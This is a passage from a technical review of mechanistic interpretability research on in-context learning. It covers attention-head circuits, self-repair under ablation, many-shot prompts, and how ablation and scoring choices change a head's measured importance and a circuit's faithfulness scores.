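The three figures are similar, even though a prompt without examples involves no in-context learning. The zero-shot ranking resembles the one-shot ranking almost as much as the five-shot ranking does. Much of the overlap may therefore come from heads that the model needs to read and answer the question, with or without examples.

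A correlation of 0.41 also doesn't measure how much the important heads changed, because it covers all 4,608 heads and the order of the many unimportant ones may be largely noise. Wessel gave more weight to the top of the ranking for this reason. A useful baseline would be the correlation between two five-shot rankings from different samples of prompts. If that were also near 0.41, it would mean that the shot count made almost no difference.

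Other results in the study suggest that some components do become more important as examples are added. Attention heads that mattered with one or five examples tended to have higher prefix-matching scores than heads that mattered with none. With zero or one example, removing any single MLP from the first 30 layers left accuracy on most tasks unchanged or slightly better. With five examples, some of those MLPs became important for most tasks, which is consistent with recruitment outside the attention heads.

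The important heads also became more alike across tasks as the prompt included more examples. The researchers pruned the model for two commonsense tasks, COPA and Winogrande, using head rankings from ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy fell sharply after they removed 70 per cent of the heads. With five examples, ReCoRD's ranking preserved accuracy about as well as each task's own ranking.

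In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) selected heads in Llama 2 7B by their FV scores, using prompts with four to ten examples. They needed reliable function vectors for a method of estimating a model's uncertainty. Their tasks included classifying news topics (AG News) and emotions, and multiple-choice versions of HellaSwag (commonsense) and GSM8K (arithmetic). Many of the same heads recurred at different shot counts, and function vectors from neighbouring shot counts became almost identical in direction as examples were added.

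This is evidence that the set of heads stays stable on fairly realistic tasks, but only over a range in which Gemma's accuracy on ABA patterns had already levelled off. Chung and colleagues plot the overlap between heads but don't report it as a number. Comparing only neighbouring shot counts can also hide a gradual drift. If the vectors on either side of each of the six steps from four to ten examples had a cosine similarity of 0.98, and every step rotated the vector in the same direction, the first and last vectors would have a similarity of only 0.36.

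Neither study establishes whether the heads that carry the answer with one example still carry it with ten on a realistic benchmark. Bansal and colleagues cover small numbers of examples, but rely on estimated importance and a correlation over all heads. Chung and colleagues intervene on individual heads, but start at four examples. Amplification is therefore the best-supported account for ABA and ABB patterns in two small models. For realistic prompts, the evidence shows some continuity between shot counts but can't yet distinguish amplification from recruitment. None of these studies offers much evidence that one method completely replaces another, although a circuit can keep its stages while the heads within them change, as happens with Qwen's symbolic induction heads.

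## Why the work is spread over many heads, and what longer prompts do

If many heads do the same job, a stage of a circuit can keep working even when different heads carry it out. In the label-retrieval circuit that Gao and Gao traced, about ninety reader heads look up the label, and removing any one of them hardly affects the answer. The table shows how much removing single heads and groups of heads changes the margin, in nats, on twelve-example prompts.

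| Model and role | Largest effect of one head | Group removed | Effect of the group | Random group of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, readers | −0.09 | 20 heads | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, brakes | +0.13 | 24 heads | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, readers | −0.09 | 20 heads | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, brakes | +0.12 | 24 heads | +1.90 | +0.12 |

The researchers chose the groups on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so lucky selection doesn't explain the results.

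The combined effect of Qwen's readers could be the sum of their separate effects. Together the twenty readers lower the margin by 0.74 nats, an average of 0.037 each, which is well below the largest single effect. Llama's brakes are harder to explain this way. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 in turn. No removal moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 moved it by 0.03 or less. For 24 heads to add up to 1.90 nats, at least fourteen of the other seventeen would have to be brakes, even if each had the maximum effect. The brakes therefore probably do more as a group than their separate effects suggest, although the 95 per cent interval for the group is wide, from 1.12 to 2.67.

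Anyone who had stopped after the single removals would have concluded that Llama's upper layers contain no important heads for this task.

### A limit on what one head can write

Gao and Gao explain the large groups by how little each head can add to the answer. The final residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all heads and MLPs, so the margin is a sum too, and each component's term in it is its direct contribution. For a head that copies labels, this contribution can be no larger than

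m × ‖W_OV Δv‖ × ‖w‖ / ρ.

Here m is the share of the head's attention that goes to the labels, and Δv is the difference between the vectors it reads at the two kinds of label. W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct label over the other. The model divides the final residual stream by its size, ρ, before computing its output. Double bars denote a vector's length.

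In Qwen, no head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. If heads supply a margin of M nats and none can add more than β, at least M/β heads must contribute. An answer with a margin of 1.3 nats would need at least seven heads, since 1.3/0.2 = 6.5.

However, 1.3 nats is the change in Qwen's margin when the last sentence is replaced with one of the other class. The margin itself averages 0.68 nats on these prompts and needs only four heads. When the sentence is replaced, a head can go from adding 0.2 nats to subtracting 0.2, a change of 0.4, so the minimum is again four. Qwen uses many more than that. The fourteen heads with the largest direct contributions account for half of the change, and it takes 46 to reach 80 per cent. In SmolLM3, it takes eight heads to reach half and 45 to reach 80 per cent.

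The limit also applies only to direct contributions, and readers work mostly through later components. Of the 1.33-nat swing, readers contributed 0.36 directly, while the last six layers of attention, where the copiers are, contributed 1.12 and the late MLPs contributed 0.25 in the opposite direction. A head can have a large effect on the answer while contributing almost nothing to it directly. Patching the two heads that supply the class of the last sentence moved the margin by 0.53 nats, but by only 0.01 when the later attention queries and MLPs were held fixed. The limit therefore gives a reason for having several copiers, but it can't show that the model needs ninety readers.

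A direct test weakly supported the limit. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven copiers with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, with an interval that included zero.

They also tested whether a few strong readers could do the work of many. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels and 0.25 with symbols such as "foo", compared with 0.04 and 0.03 for three random heads. So extra output does help. They then removed the other seventeen readers in the group of twenty and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four:

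| Intervention | Rare-word labels | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen readers removed | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Seventeen removed, three amplified fourfold | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Amplification recovered about half of the loss with rare words and hardly any with symbols. Amplifying by a factor of eight made performance worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the seventeen heads carry information that the other three lack. The amplification itself could also cause part of the failure, because later layers may respond poorly to outputs several times their usual size. Either way, too little output from each head can't be the whole explanation.

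The limit also does not explain why each head's output is so small. The 0.2 nats is a measurement of a trained model, and larger weights would raise it. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work across many heads. They find that the work is more spread out in larger Qwen3 models, where the largest single reader's effect falls from 22 per cent of the margin in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 15 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

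### How a head divides its attention among the labels

Each reader also has a limited amount of attention. The formula for how the gate works, given earlier in a simplified form, reads in full:

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

- m is the share of the head's attention that goes to matching labels, those whose sentence has the same class as the last one.
- n is the number of matching labels, and N is the number of all labels in the examples.
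- L is a matching label's attention score, the number that the softmax turns into a weight. Non-matching labels have a score of zero, so each of them has a weight of one.
- S is the score of the attention sink.
- r is the combined weight of all other tokens.

The algebra only restates how softmax attention works. The empirical claim is that L, S and r are constant for a given head, so values fitted on some prompts predict its attention on others. Only the sum of r and e^S affects the result, so the two can't be estimated separately. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on twelve-example prompts with two, three, four or six classes, then kept them fixed for two new kinds of prompt.

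| Prompts | Matching labels | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve examples (fitted) | 2 to 6 | 127 of 140 heads within 0.1 | 124 of 125 heads within 0.1 |
| One example per class (predicted) | 1 | Median error 0.07 | Median error 0.04 |
| Eighteen examples (predicted) | 3 to 9 | Median error 0.15 | Median error 0.13 |

The constants also worked for prompts with one example per class, though the predictions were off by more than 0.1 for 31 per cent of Qwen's heads. The constants failed for prompts with eighteen examples, where the median errors were about twice the 0.07 limit the researchers had set for success. The formula predicted too much attention to matching labels for more than nine heads in ten.

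Head 11 in layer 29 of Qwen (L29h11) shows how the formula fails. With six matching labels, it puts 0.18 of its attention on them, or 0.030 on each. With nine, the total is 0.19, or 0.021 on each, a drop of about 30 per cent per label. Nearly all the attention on the three extra labels comes from the original six. If the formula held exactly, a head that started at 0.18 could reach as much as 0.25.

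Some of the error was to be expected, because a prompt with eighteen sentences has more ordinary words competing for attention than one with twelve, and the test kept r at its old value. But the extra words should also have reduced the sink's share of attention, and in Qwen's sharpest readers that share stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 at both lengths. Each head seems to put a nearly fixed share of its attention on the sink and another on the matching labels. Gao and Gao describe this pattern but can't yet explain it.

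All the matching labels in such a prompt are the same word, so L29h11 copies about as much of that word with nine matching labels as with six. Each example has less influence when there are more of them. Head effects grow between one and ten shots, but that growth may not continue in longer prompts, because a head whose attention rises over that range may have little left to gain.

### Self-repair

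Removing one head may also have little effect because other components make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first reported it in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Anna and Paul went to the market; Paul gave an apple to", which should continue with "Anna". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, but removing all three lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which the paper calls backups, compensated.

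Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. After replacing that output with the head's output on unrelated text, they compute

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the ablation would credit the head with 0.2 instead of 0.5.

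On ordinary text, many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the removed head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions. When the removed layer was near the middle, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

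Later components can offset a loss in several ways:

- **Backup.** Another head starts to do the removed head's job.
- **Released opposition.** Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally oppose the name movers account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in GPT-2 small.
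- **Normalization.** Removing a head often makes the final residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, and they treat the number as a rough indication.

Two 2026 preprints disagree about how much real backup there is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant components that become active when the name movers fail. Removing the three name movers changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

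To find such heads, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a head grows once the name movers are gone. This measure ranked a true backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead began by removing three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the success rate fell to 40 per cent, which is no better than chance. So the search works only if the researcher already knows which heads the backups stand in for.

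Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from the company Lexsi Labs, argue that nothing switches on. In four models that judged statements true or false, they weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most and measured how the contribution of later components changed. They describe the result with a straight line:

E(λ) = a + γλ.

E is the later component's contribution to the right answer. λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. If a component switches on, E should stay flat and then jump as λ changes. If it responds at a constant rate, E should follow a straight line. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses at two values in between quite well. The slope was negative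 in 52 of the 68, so those components contributed more as the signal weakened.

The two accounts are more similar than they sound. A component with a = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the intact model, so removing it has no effect and it looks dormant. When the signal it responds to disappears, it contributes 0.5 and looks like a backup, although its response to that signal has not changed. Under both accounts, a test on the intact model can miss such a component.

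Ahmad and colleagues find that normalization explains at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined, far less than one would expect from Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, and their prompts contain no examples, so their figures may not carry over to heads that copy labels.

It isn't known how much self-repair contributes to the tiny effects of removing single reader heads in Gao and Gao's study. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, but Gao and Gao's data contain some signs of self-repair. When they removed all the heads outside their original circuit in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, the margin fell by 0.36 nats with rare-word labels and 0.19 with symbols. The effects of removing the same heads one at a time added up to losses of only 0.01 and 0.08. Removing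 some of these heads alone raised the margin, but removing them once the others were gone did not, as we would expect if they oppose the others. Gao and Gao did not test whether a single reader head becomes necessary after other reader heads are removed, which is the comparison that Gong and colleagues' method makes.

Removing a group of heads reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. After twenty readers are removed, about seventy remain and may compensate, so 0.74 nats could understate what the twenty normally do. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little when function vector heads stay in place has the same limitation. It shows that the model can manage few-shot tasks without the induction heads, but they could still be doing useful work in the intact model if the function vector heads compensate when they are removed.

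### Prompts with dozens to thousands of examples

The head-level experiments so far use at most twenty examples. No study seems to have traced individual heads in many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds or thousands of examples. The closest is a fine-tuning experiment by Gao and Gao, who briefly trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on many-shot prompts and another on few-shot prompts. They expected many-shot training to strengthen the brakes, but removing the brakes afterwards had about the same effect in both copies (+1.32 and +1.44 nats). Removing the readers hurt performance about three times as much as it had before training, again in both copies. The experiment measures some effects of fine-tuning, but not how heads behave inside a long prompt.

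The other evidence is behavioural. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that accuracy keeps rising with thousands of examples on many datasets with a large number of labels. They also found that the gains don't come from later examples attending to earlier ones, which could have helped the model represent each example better. This result fits a circuit like Gao and Gao's, in which each label token stores the class of its own sentence and the model attends to those tokens at the end, but it would fit other mechanisms equally well.

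If the model consults its examples at the end, it may use only the few that resemble the question, or it may need all of them. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, designed a behavioural test for this. At each of seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, they delete either the 10 per cent of examples most similar to the question or the 10 per cent least similar. Their "sample learning ratio" is

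SLR = average of (score without the least similar / score without the most similar).

If a model scores 80 per cent without the least similar examples and 64 per cent without the most similar, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio well above 1 means the most similar examples matter more than the least similar ones.

Classification tasks had high ratios. Deleting similar examples could also delete the right label from the prompt, so Zou and colleagues ran a second version that replaced those examples with dissimilar ones with the same labels, and they found the same pattern. Mathematics, summarization and most of the reasoning tasks had ratios near 1, and the researchers classify them as tasks that require learning from all the examples.

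The ratio alone does not justify that classification. A ratio near 1 means that similar examples are no more useful than dissimilar ones, which would also be true if the model ignored the examples or needed only one or two to learn the answer format. Zou and colleagues list the harder version of ARC, a set of science questions, among the tasks that need all the examples, but they also report that ARC gains little from additional ones. The "all examples" label is more convincing for summarization, where scores rose with prompt length. Even there, a better test would be to delete increasing numbers of random examples and check whether the score falls steadily.

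Longer prompts also affected the two groups of tasks differently. On the classification-type tasks, all twelve models improved up to 16,000 tokens, and several declined after 32,000. On the other tasks, many struggled at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and every model got worse between 32,000 and 128,000. The models date from 2024, so these thresholds are probably out of date, but the results show that a benchmark made up of classification tasks can overstate how well a model uses a long prompt.

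*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence. Its system stores examples in groups, retrieves some of the groups for each question and lets the model attend only to those. On average, it keeps more than 95 per cent of the accuracy of the best method tested, so a model can often do without most of the examples on a given question. But a separate retrieval step selects the groups, so the result doesn't show that a model with access to all the examples would pick out the same groups by itself.

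The classification results don't fit the twelve-example circuit well. Gao and Gao's readers respond to a sentence's class rather than its particular words, but in the many-shot tests, the choice of sentences next to a label matters even when the label stays the same. This may be partly because some classes are harder to tell apart. CLINC150, one of the datasets, sorts requests to an assistant into 150 kinds, and a model may not represent such fine distinctions as cleanly as it does animals and food. It may then have to rely on resemblance between individual sentences.

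Picking out one similar example also becomes harder as a prompt grows. Suppose a head attends only to labels, and every label has a score of zero except the one after the most similar example. To put half of its attention on that label, the head must give it a score of ln(N − 1) when there are N examples, which is 2.4 for twelve examples and 6.9 for a thousand. A head whose scores stayed the same would spread its attention more thinly as examples were added, as L29h11 does on a small scale between twelve and eighteen examples. Models benefit from similar examples in long prompts, so either some heads separate them by larger scores or many heads each contribute a little. Measuring attention scores and ablating heads in prompts of increasing length could show which.

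## How scoring and ablation choices change a head's apparent importance

If removing the same heads does more damage at one prompt length than at another, the circuit has not necessarily changed. The measured damage also depends on how well the model did beforehand, how the researcher counts errors and what replaces the heads' missing output. A difference in any of these can look like a change in the circuit.

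### One ablation on several scales

Crosbie and Shutova ran their two-way pattern tasks with both five and ten examples. The table shows how removing the 1 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores affected Llama-3-8B's accuracy. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The accuracies are averages from their paper, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Task | Examples | Full model (%) | Without induction heads (%) | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Log-odds lost |
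|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 5 | 67.3 | 61.9 | 5.4 | 31% | 0.24 |
| Repetition | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 31.6 | 77% | 1.96 |
| Word pairs | 5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 11.0 | 33% | 0.64 |
| Word pairs | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 3.2 | 6% | 1.88 |

The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50 per cent and grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100. (For Repetition with five examples, the published table prints the change as −6.4 points, but its own accuracies differ by 5.4.)

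On Repetition, the heads matter more with ten examples on every scale. On word pairs, their effect shrinks to less than a third of its size in percentage points but nearly triples in log-odds. The two scales still disagree after the effect of random heads is subtracted, with the difference falling from 10.0 to 3.1 percentage points but rising from 0.57 to 1.72 in log-odds.

The scale also affects comparisons between tasks. With ten examples, Repetition loses ten times as many points as word pairs do, but almost the same amount in log-odds.

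The last log-odds figure depends on about three errors, because the full model scored 99.4 per cent on 512 items. One error more or fewer would put the loss between 1.6 and 2.3. The published accuracies are also averages over three selections of examples, and the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. Still, the growth would disappear only if the full model had made about ten errors. InternLM2-20B shows the same reversal on this task. Its loss falls from 10.3 to 5.6 points but rises from 0.51 to 0.88 in log-odds, and its full model makes more than twenty errors with ten examples.

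Neither log-odds nor percentage points are the correct scale in general. Removing the heads raised the number of errors on word pairs from about 3 to about 19 out of 512. The removal may have weakened the model's preference for the right answer on every item, with most margins large enough to keep the answer correct. Log-odds would then be the better measure. Percentage points would be better if the removal changed the answers to about 16 items and left the rest unaffected, which may also be what happened. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it records only which label scores highest.

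Gao and Gao use the margin on each item, but margins have problems too. Qwen3-4B's margin was 5.40 nats with natural labels and 1.62 with symbols, so a one-nat loss is 19 per cent of the margin with natural labels and 62 per cent with symbols. Removing a head that raises both labels equally, as Yang, Cho and Inoue's task-recognition heads roughly do, also leaves the margin between them unchanged.

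### Floors and ceilings

If a model is already guessing, ablation can't lower its accuracy, so it seems harmless whatever the heads do (a floor effect). Ablation can also seem harmless when the model does the task so easily that damage hardly changes its answers, as with the two-way word pairs (a ceiling effect).

Adding examples can move a task from one towards the other. To see what this does to the results, suppose that removing some heads always halves the model's log-odds, whatever the task or the number of examples:

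| Task | Examples | Full model (%) | After halving the log-odds (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 5 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 8.4 |
| Repetition | 10 | 91.3 | 76.4 | 14.9 |
| Word pairs | 5 | 83.1 | 68.9 | 14.2 |
| Word pairs | 10 | 99.4 | 92.8 | 6.6 |

With more examples, the imaginary ablation causes a larger drop in score on Repetition and a smaller one on word pairs, as in the real data, even though the ablation does the same thing every time. The size of the drop changes because the extra examples raise the Repetition score from near the floor and push the word-pair score against the ceiling.

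In the real data, the loss on word pairs is a nearly constant fraction of the log-odds, 40 per cent with five examples and 37 per cent with ten. On Repetition, the fraction rises from 33 to 83 per cent. So Llama-3-8B's dependence on these heads for Repetition grows on every scale tried here, while the results for word pairs are compatible with growth, decline or no change.

The floor also limits how much a large ablation can show. When Crosbie and Shutova removed 3 per cent of heads, accuracy on Repetition fell by 17.3 points to 50.0 per cent with five examples, and by 39.8 points to 51.5 per cent with ten. In both cases the model lost practically all the accuracy it had above chance. The loss was larger with ten examples because the model started with higher accuracy.

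The scoring method also affects how far a damaged model's accuracy can fall. Crosbie and Shutova take the more probable of two permitted labels as the model's answer, so a badly damaged model scores about 50 per cent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), a preprint on models of up to four billion parameters, takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so a damaged model can score zero. Li and Subramani also tried to track the importance of circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, but found the results hard to interpret because the model was near chance for most of training.

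### What replaces the missing head

The value that replaces a head's output determines which information the model loses. Consider a head that contributes to a prompt with the labels "foo" and "bar":

| Replacement | What the model keeps from the head | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Nothing | Everything, including any constant output that later layers rely on |
| Average over natural text | Whatever the head adds to text in general | Anything particular to few-shot prompts, including their format and labels |
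| Average over matched prompts | The format and the pair of labels as well | What varies between those prompts, such as which label is right |
| Output from one matched prompt (resampling) | The same format and pair of labels | The same information, with another prompt's put in its place |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the value used to replace an ablated activation helps define the task. Their clearest example comes from tiny transformers compiled from a program rather than trained, so the true algorithm is known. One of these models computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input, so replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the model.

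The connection belongs to the circuit only if working out the position is part of the task. Earlier researchers counted it as part of the true circuit, which three automatic search methods based on resampling failed to recover fully. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the true circuit as well, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The two main studies of induction heads and few-shot accuracy replaced the outputs of ablated heads with different averages. Crosbie and Shutova averaged each head's output over 500 texts of 3,000 tokens, made by joining sentences from MNLI, a dataset of written and spoken English. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their few-shot task data. For function vector (FV) heads, the effect of ablation depends on whether the average covers one task or many. A head's average over correct prompts for one task is its part of the function vector, so substituting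 that average would preserve the head's information about the task. An average over many tasks removes that information but keeps what few-shot prompts have in common. Yin and Steinhardt presumably averaged over many tasks, since ablating FV heads seriously reduced few-shot accuracy. They also tried replacing outputs with zeros and with the output of another randomly chosen head, and report that their findings held.

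Gao and Gao had trouble with a natural-text average in a much larger ablation, which left only their circuit working at the final arrow in Qwen3-4B. For comparison, they kept a random set of heads of about the same size, or no heads. The table shows the remaining margins in nats.

| Replacement for the other heads | Labels | Full model | Circuit kept | Random heads kept | No heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
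| Average over natural text | Rare words | 1.13 | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Average over natural text | Symbols | 0.55 | −0.88 | −0.79 | −0.81 |
| Output from a matched prompt | Rare words | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Output from a matched prompt | Symbols | 0.55 | 0.27 | −0.10 | −0.14 |

When averages over natural text replaced the outputs of the removed heads, it made no difference which heads remained. With averages over matched prompts, the circuit did clearly better than random heads, and even the random sets did much better than they had with natural-text averages. The circuit had 67 heads in the natural-text test and 79 in the matched one, but twelve extra heads can't explain that improvement. Gao and Gao explain that the natural-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' own outputs as averages over the test prompts were. Replacing a thousand heads with natural-text averages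 pushed the residual stream outside the range that the late layers normally receive.

This doesn't necessarily invalidate Crosbie and Shutova's results. They removed only about 10 or 30 of 1,024 heads, so nearly all the heads writing to the residual stream still worked normally. If the errors from separate heads point in unrelated directions, ten of them together shift the residual stream about a tenth as far as a thousand would. The damage also depended on which heads they removed, since removing induction heads hurt performance on Repetition far more than removing random ones.

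A smaller concern is that, on a prompt full of repeated labels, an induction head's output probably differs more from its average on ordinary sentences than a random head's does. Replacing the output with that average would then disturb the residual stream more, apart from the information lost. Repeating the ablation with averages over matched prompts would show how much of the 31.6 points comes from that disturbance.

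Resampling can give misleading scores even when the prompts are matched. Gao and Gao's files stored several versions of each prompt in a row, and their first resampling test took replacements from the next prompt in the file. For natural labels, that was the same prompt with the labels exchanged, so the replacement supplied evidence for the wrong answer. For symbols, it was the same prompt with another pair of invented labels, which could only help the circuit. Correcting the mistake changed the score of Qwen's circuit on symbol prompts from 0.49 nats above the full model to 0.28 below it, although the heads in the circuit were the same.

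Resampling also lowered the circuit's margin by 0.5 to 0.9 nats more than averaging did when the labels were natural words, but not when they were symbols. If effects were additive, the two methods would lower the margin equally on average. A replacement from a prompt with the same answer would leave the margin unchanged, and one from a prompt with the other answer would lower it twice as much as averaging does. The extra drop suggests that the model's later layers don't respond in proportion to contrary evidence. A comparison between symbols and natural labels could therefore depend on the method used.

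### Matched random controls

Random controls need to match the removed heads in layer as well as number. In Qwen, Gao and Gao replaced all the heads outside the 79-head circuit in one group of layers at a time. On prompts with rare-word labels, replacing those in the first twenty layers lowered the margin by 0.29 nats, while replacing those in the last eight raised it by 0.17 nats. A control from the wrong layers could therefore mislead even about the direction of the effect.

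The number of random sets matters too. Crosbie and Shutova used three, so even if the induction heads were no different from random ones, ablating them would do the most damage of the four sets a quarter of the time. The gaps on the letter tasks are far too large for this to be a serious objection, but it matters for benchmark differences of a few points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses 100 random sets of connections for each of 75 circuits, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets.

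Such a clean sweep also shows that random sets are easy to beat. Most components do little for any given task, so a set that helps with nearly every task will pass as easily as one that does something particular to the task being studied. Li and Subramani therefore used two controls on six tasks, which included addition, completing a sentence with the right name and school science questions. For the easier control, they drew random components of the same types, heads for heads and MLPs for MLPs, and computed

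necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

Most circuits passed the easier control. The harder control was to remove the circuits found for the other tasks. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than removing the other tasks' circuits did on average, and with another method it did 5.4 points more. By this test the circuits were important but hardly specific to their tasks.

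The result may not extend to sets of attention heads, because these circuits contain many MLPs. In the Gemma 2 models, MLPs make up more than 90 per cent of the circuits that one method found. But the harder control would still be useful in the dispute over induction heads, because it would show whether Repetition depends on them more than on heads chosen for an unrelated task. Yin and Steinhardt's ablation with exclusion comes close to this control by comparing two families of heads chosen on different tests.

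The choice of scoring method can change which components end up in a circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate the effect of patching each component without patching them one at a time. For the same task, the circuits found by the two methods shared only 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either one. Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. If one study ranks heads by one method on a toy task and another ranks them by a different method on a benchmark, we should expect low overlap even if both tasks use the same heads.

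### Why faithfulness scores are fragile

Faithfulness, how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour, depends on all these choices and on a few more. Miller and colleagues tested the best-known example, the GPT-2 small circuit that contains the name mover heads. The original researchers reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

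- Ablating connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially. When they did this only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which best represents the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100 per cent.
- Ablating at every token position lowered it.
- Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant.
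- Using more prompts to compute the average raised the score.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before dividing or average the ratios from each prompt. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the averages gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two ratios, 75 and 200 per cent, gives 138 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios gave much higher scores, and that some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

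Miller and colleagues took the wide spread between prompts as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In the preprint *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) offer a more reassuring explanation for the extreme scores. Faithfulness is the circuit's response to a change in the prompt divided by the full model's response. When the full model barely responds, a small error in the circuit makes this ratio enormous, and they find that the worst scores tend to occur on such prompts. This explains the extreme scores well but is less convincing for the middle half of prompts, where Miller and colleagues found a spread of up to 50 percentage points.

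Small denominators especially distort comparisons between shot counts, because models often have small margins with one or two examples. The same error in nats then makes a circuit look much less faithful than it would with ten examples.

Some researchers correct for the floor by subtracting what remains when they ablate everything. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the formula is

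faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing),

where each term is the average score with only that part of the model working normally. Applied to Gao and Gao's margins with matched prompts, the correction changes which labels the circuit seems to handle better. Without it, the circuit keeps 59 per cent of the margin with rare words and 49 per cent with symbols. With it, using the model with no heads kept as "nothing", the scores are 51 per cent for rare words and 59 per cent for symbols. The margins are too uncertain for either ordering to mean much, but someone who saw only one formula could easily build an explanation on it.

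### What to hold fixed when comparing tasks

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates the instability that comes from having a limited sample of prompts from the instability that comes from the researcher's choices. More prompts reduce only the first kind. To attribute a difference between two tasks to the circuit, a study needs to keep these settings the same:

- The model and the exact heads removed, selected on prompts that aren't used to measure the damage.
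- The rule for choosing replacement values, and the token positions where they go. A single natural-text average keeps the values the same but may lie further from normal activity on one task than on another. Separate matched averages avoid that, but the researcher has to check that they match in labels and format.
- The permitted answers, and with them the level of chance.
- The wording and layout of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for making a verb agree with its subject fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, with almost no connections in common.
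- The number of examples, the balance of labels and whether labels repeat, unless one of these is what the study is about.
- The way of drawing random controls, including their layers and number.
- The score, preferably the margin on each prompt as well as accuracy.

The full model's performance is harder to hold fixed, because it changes with the task and the number of examples, but sometimes two tasks match. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B scores 91.3 per cent on Repetition and 91.5 on Recursion, so floor and ceiling effects can't explain why Crosbie and Shutova found a larger loss on Repetition (31.6 points against 23.6). InternLM2-20B also scores about the same on the two tasks (88.1 and 88.5 per cent), but it loses more on Recursion (18.2 points against 14.7).

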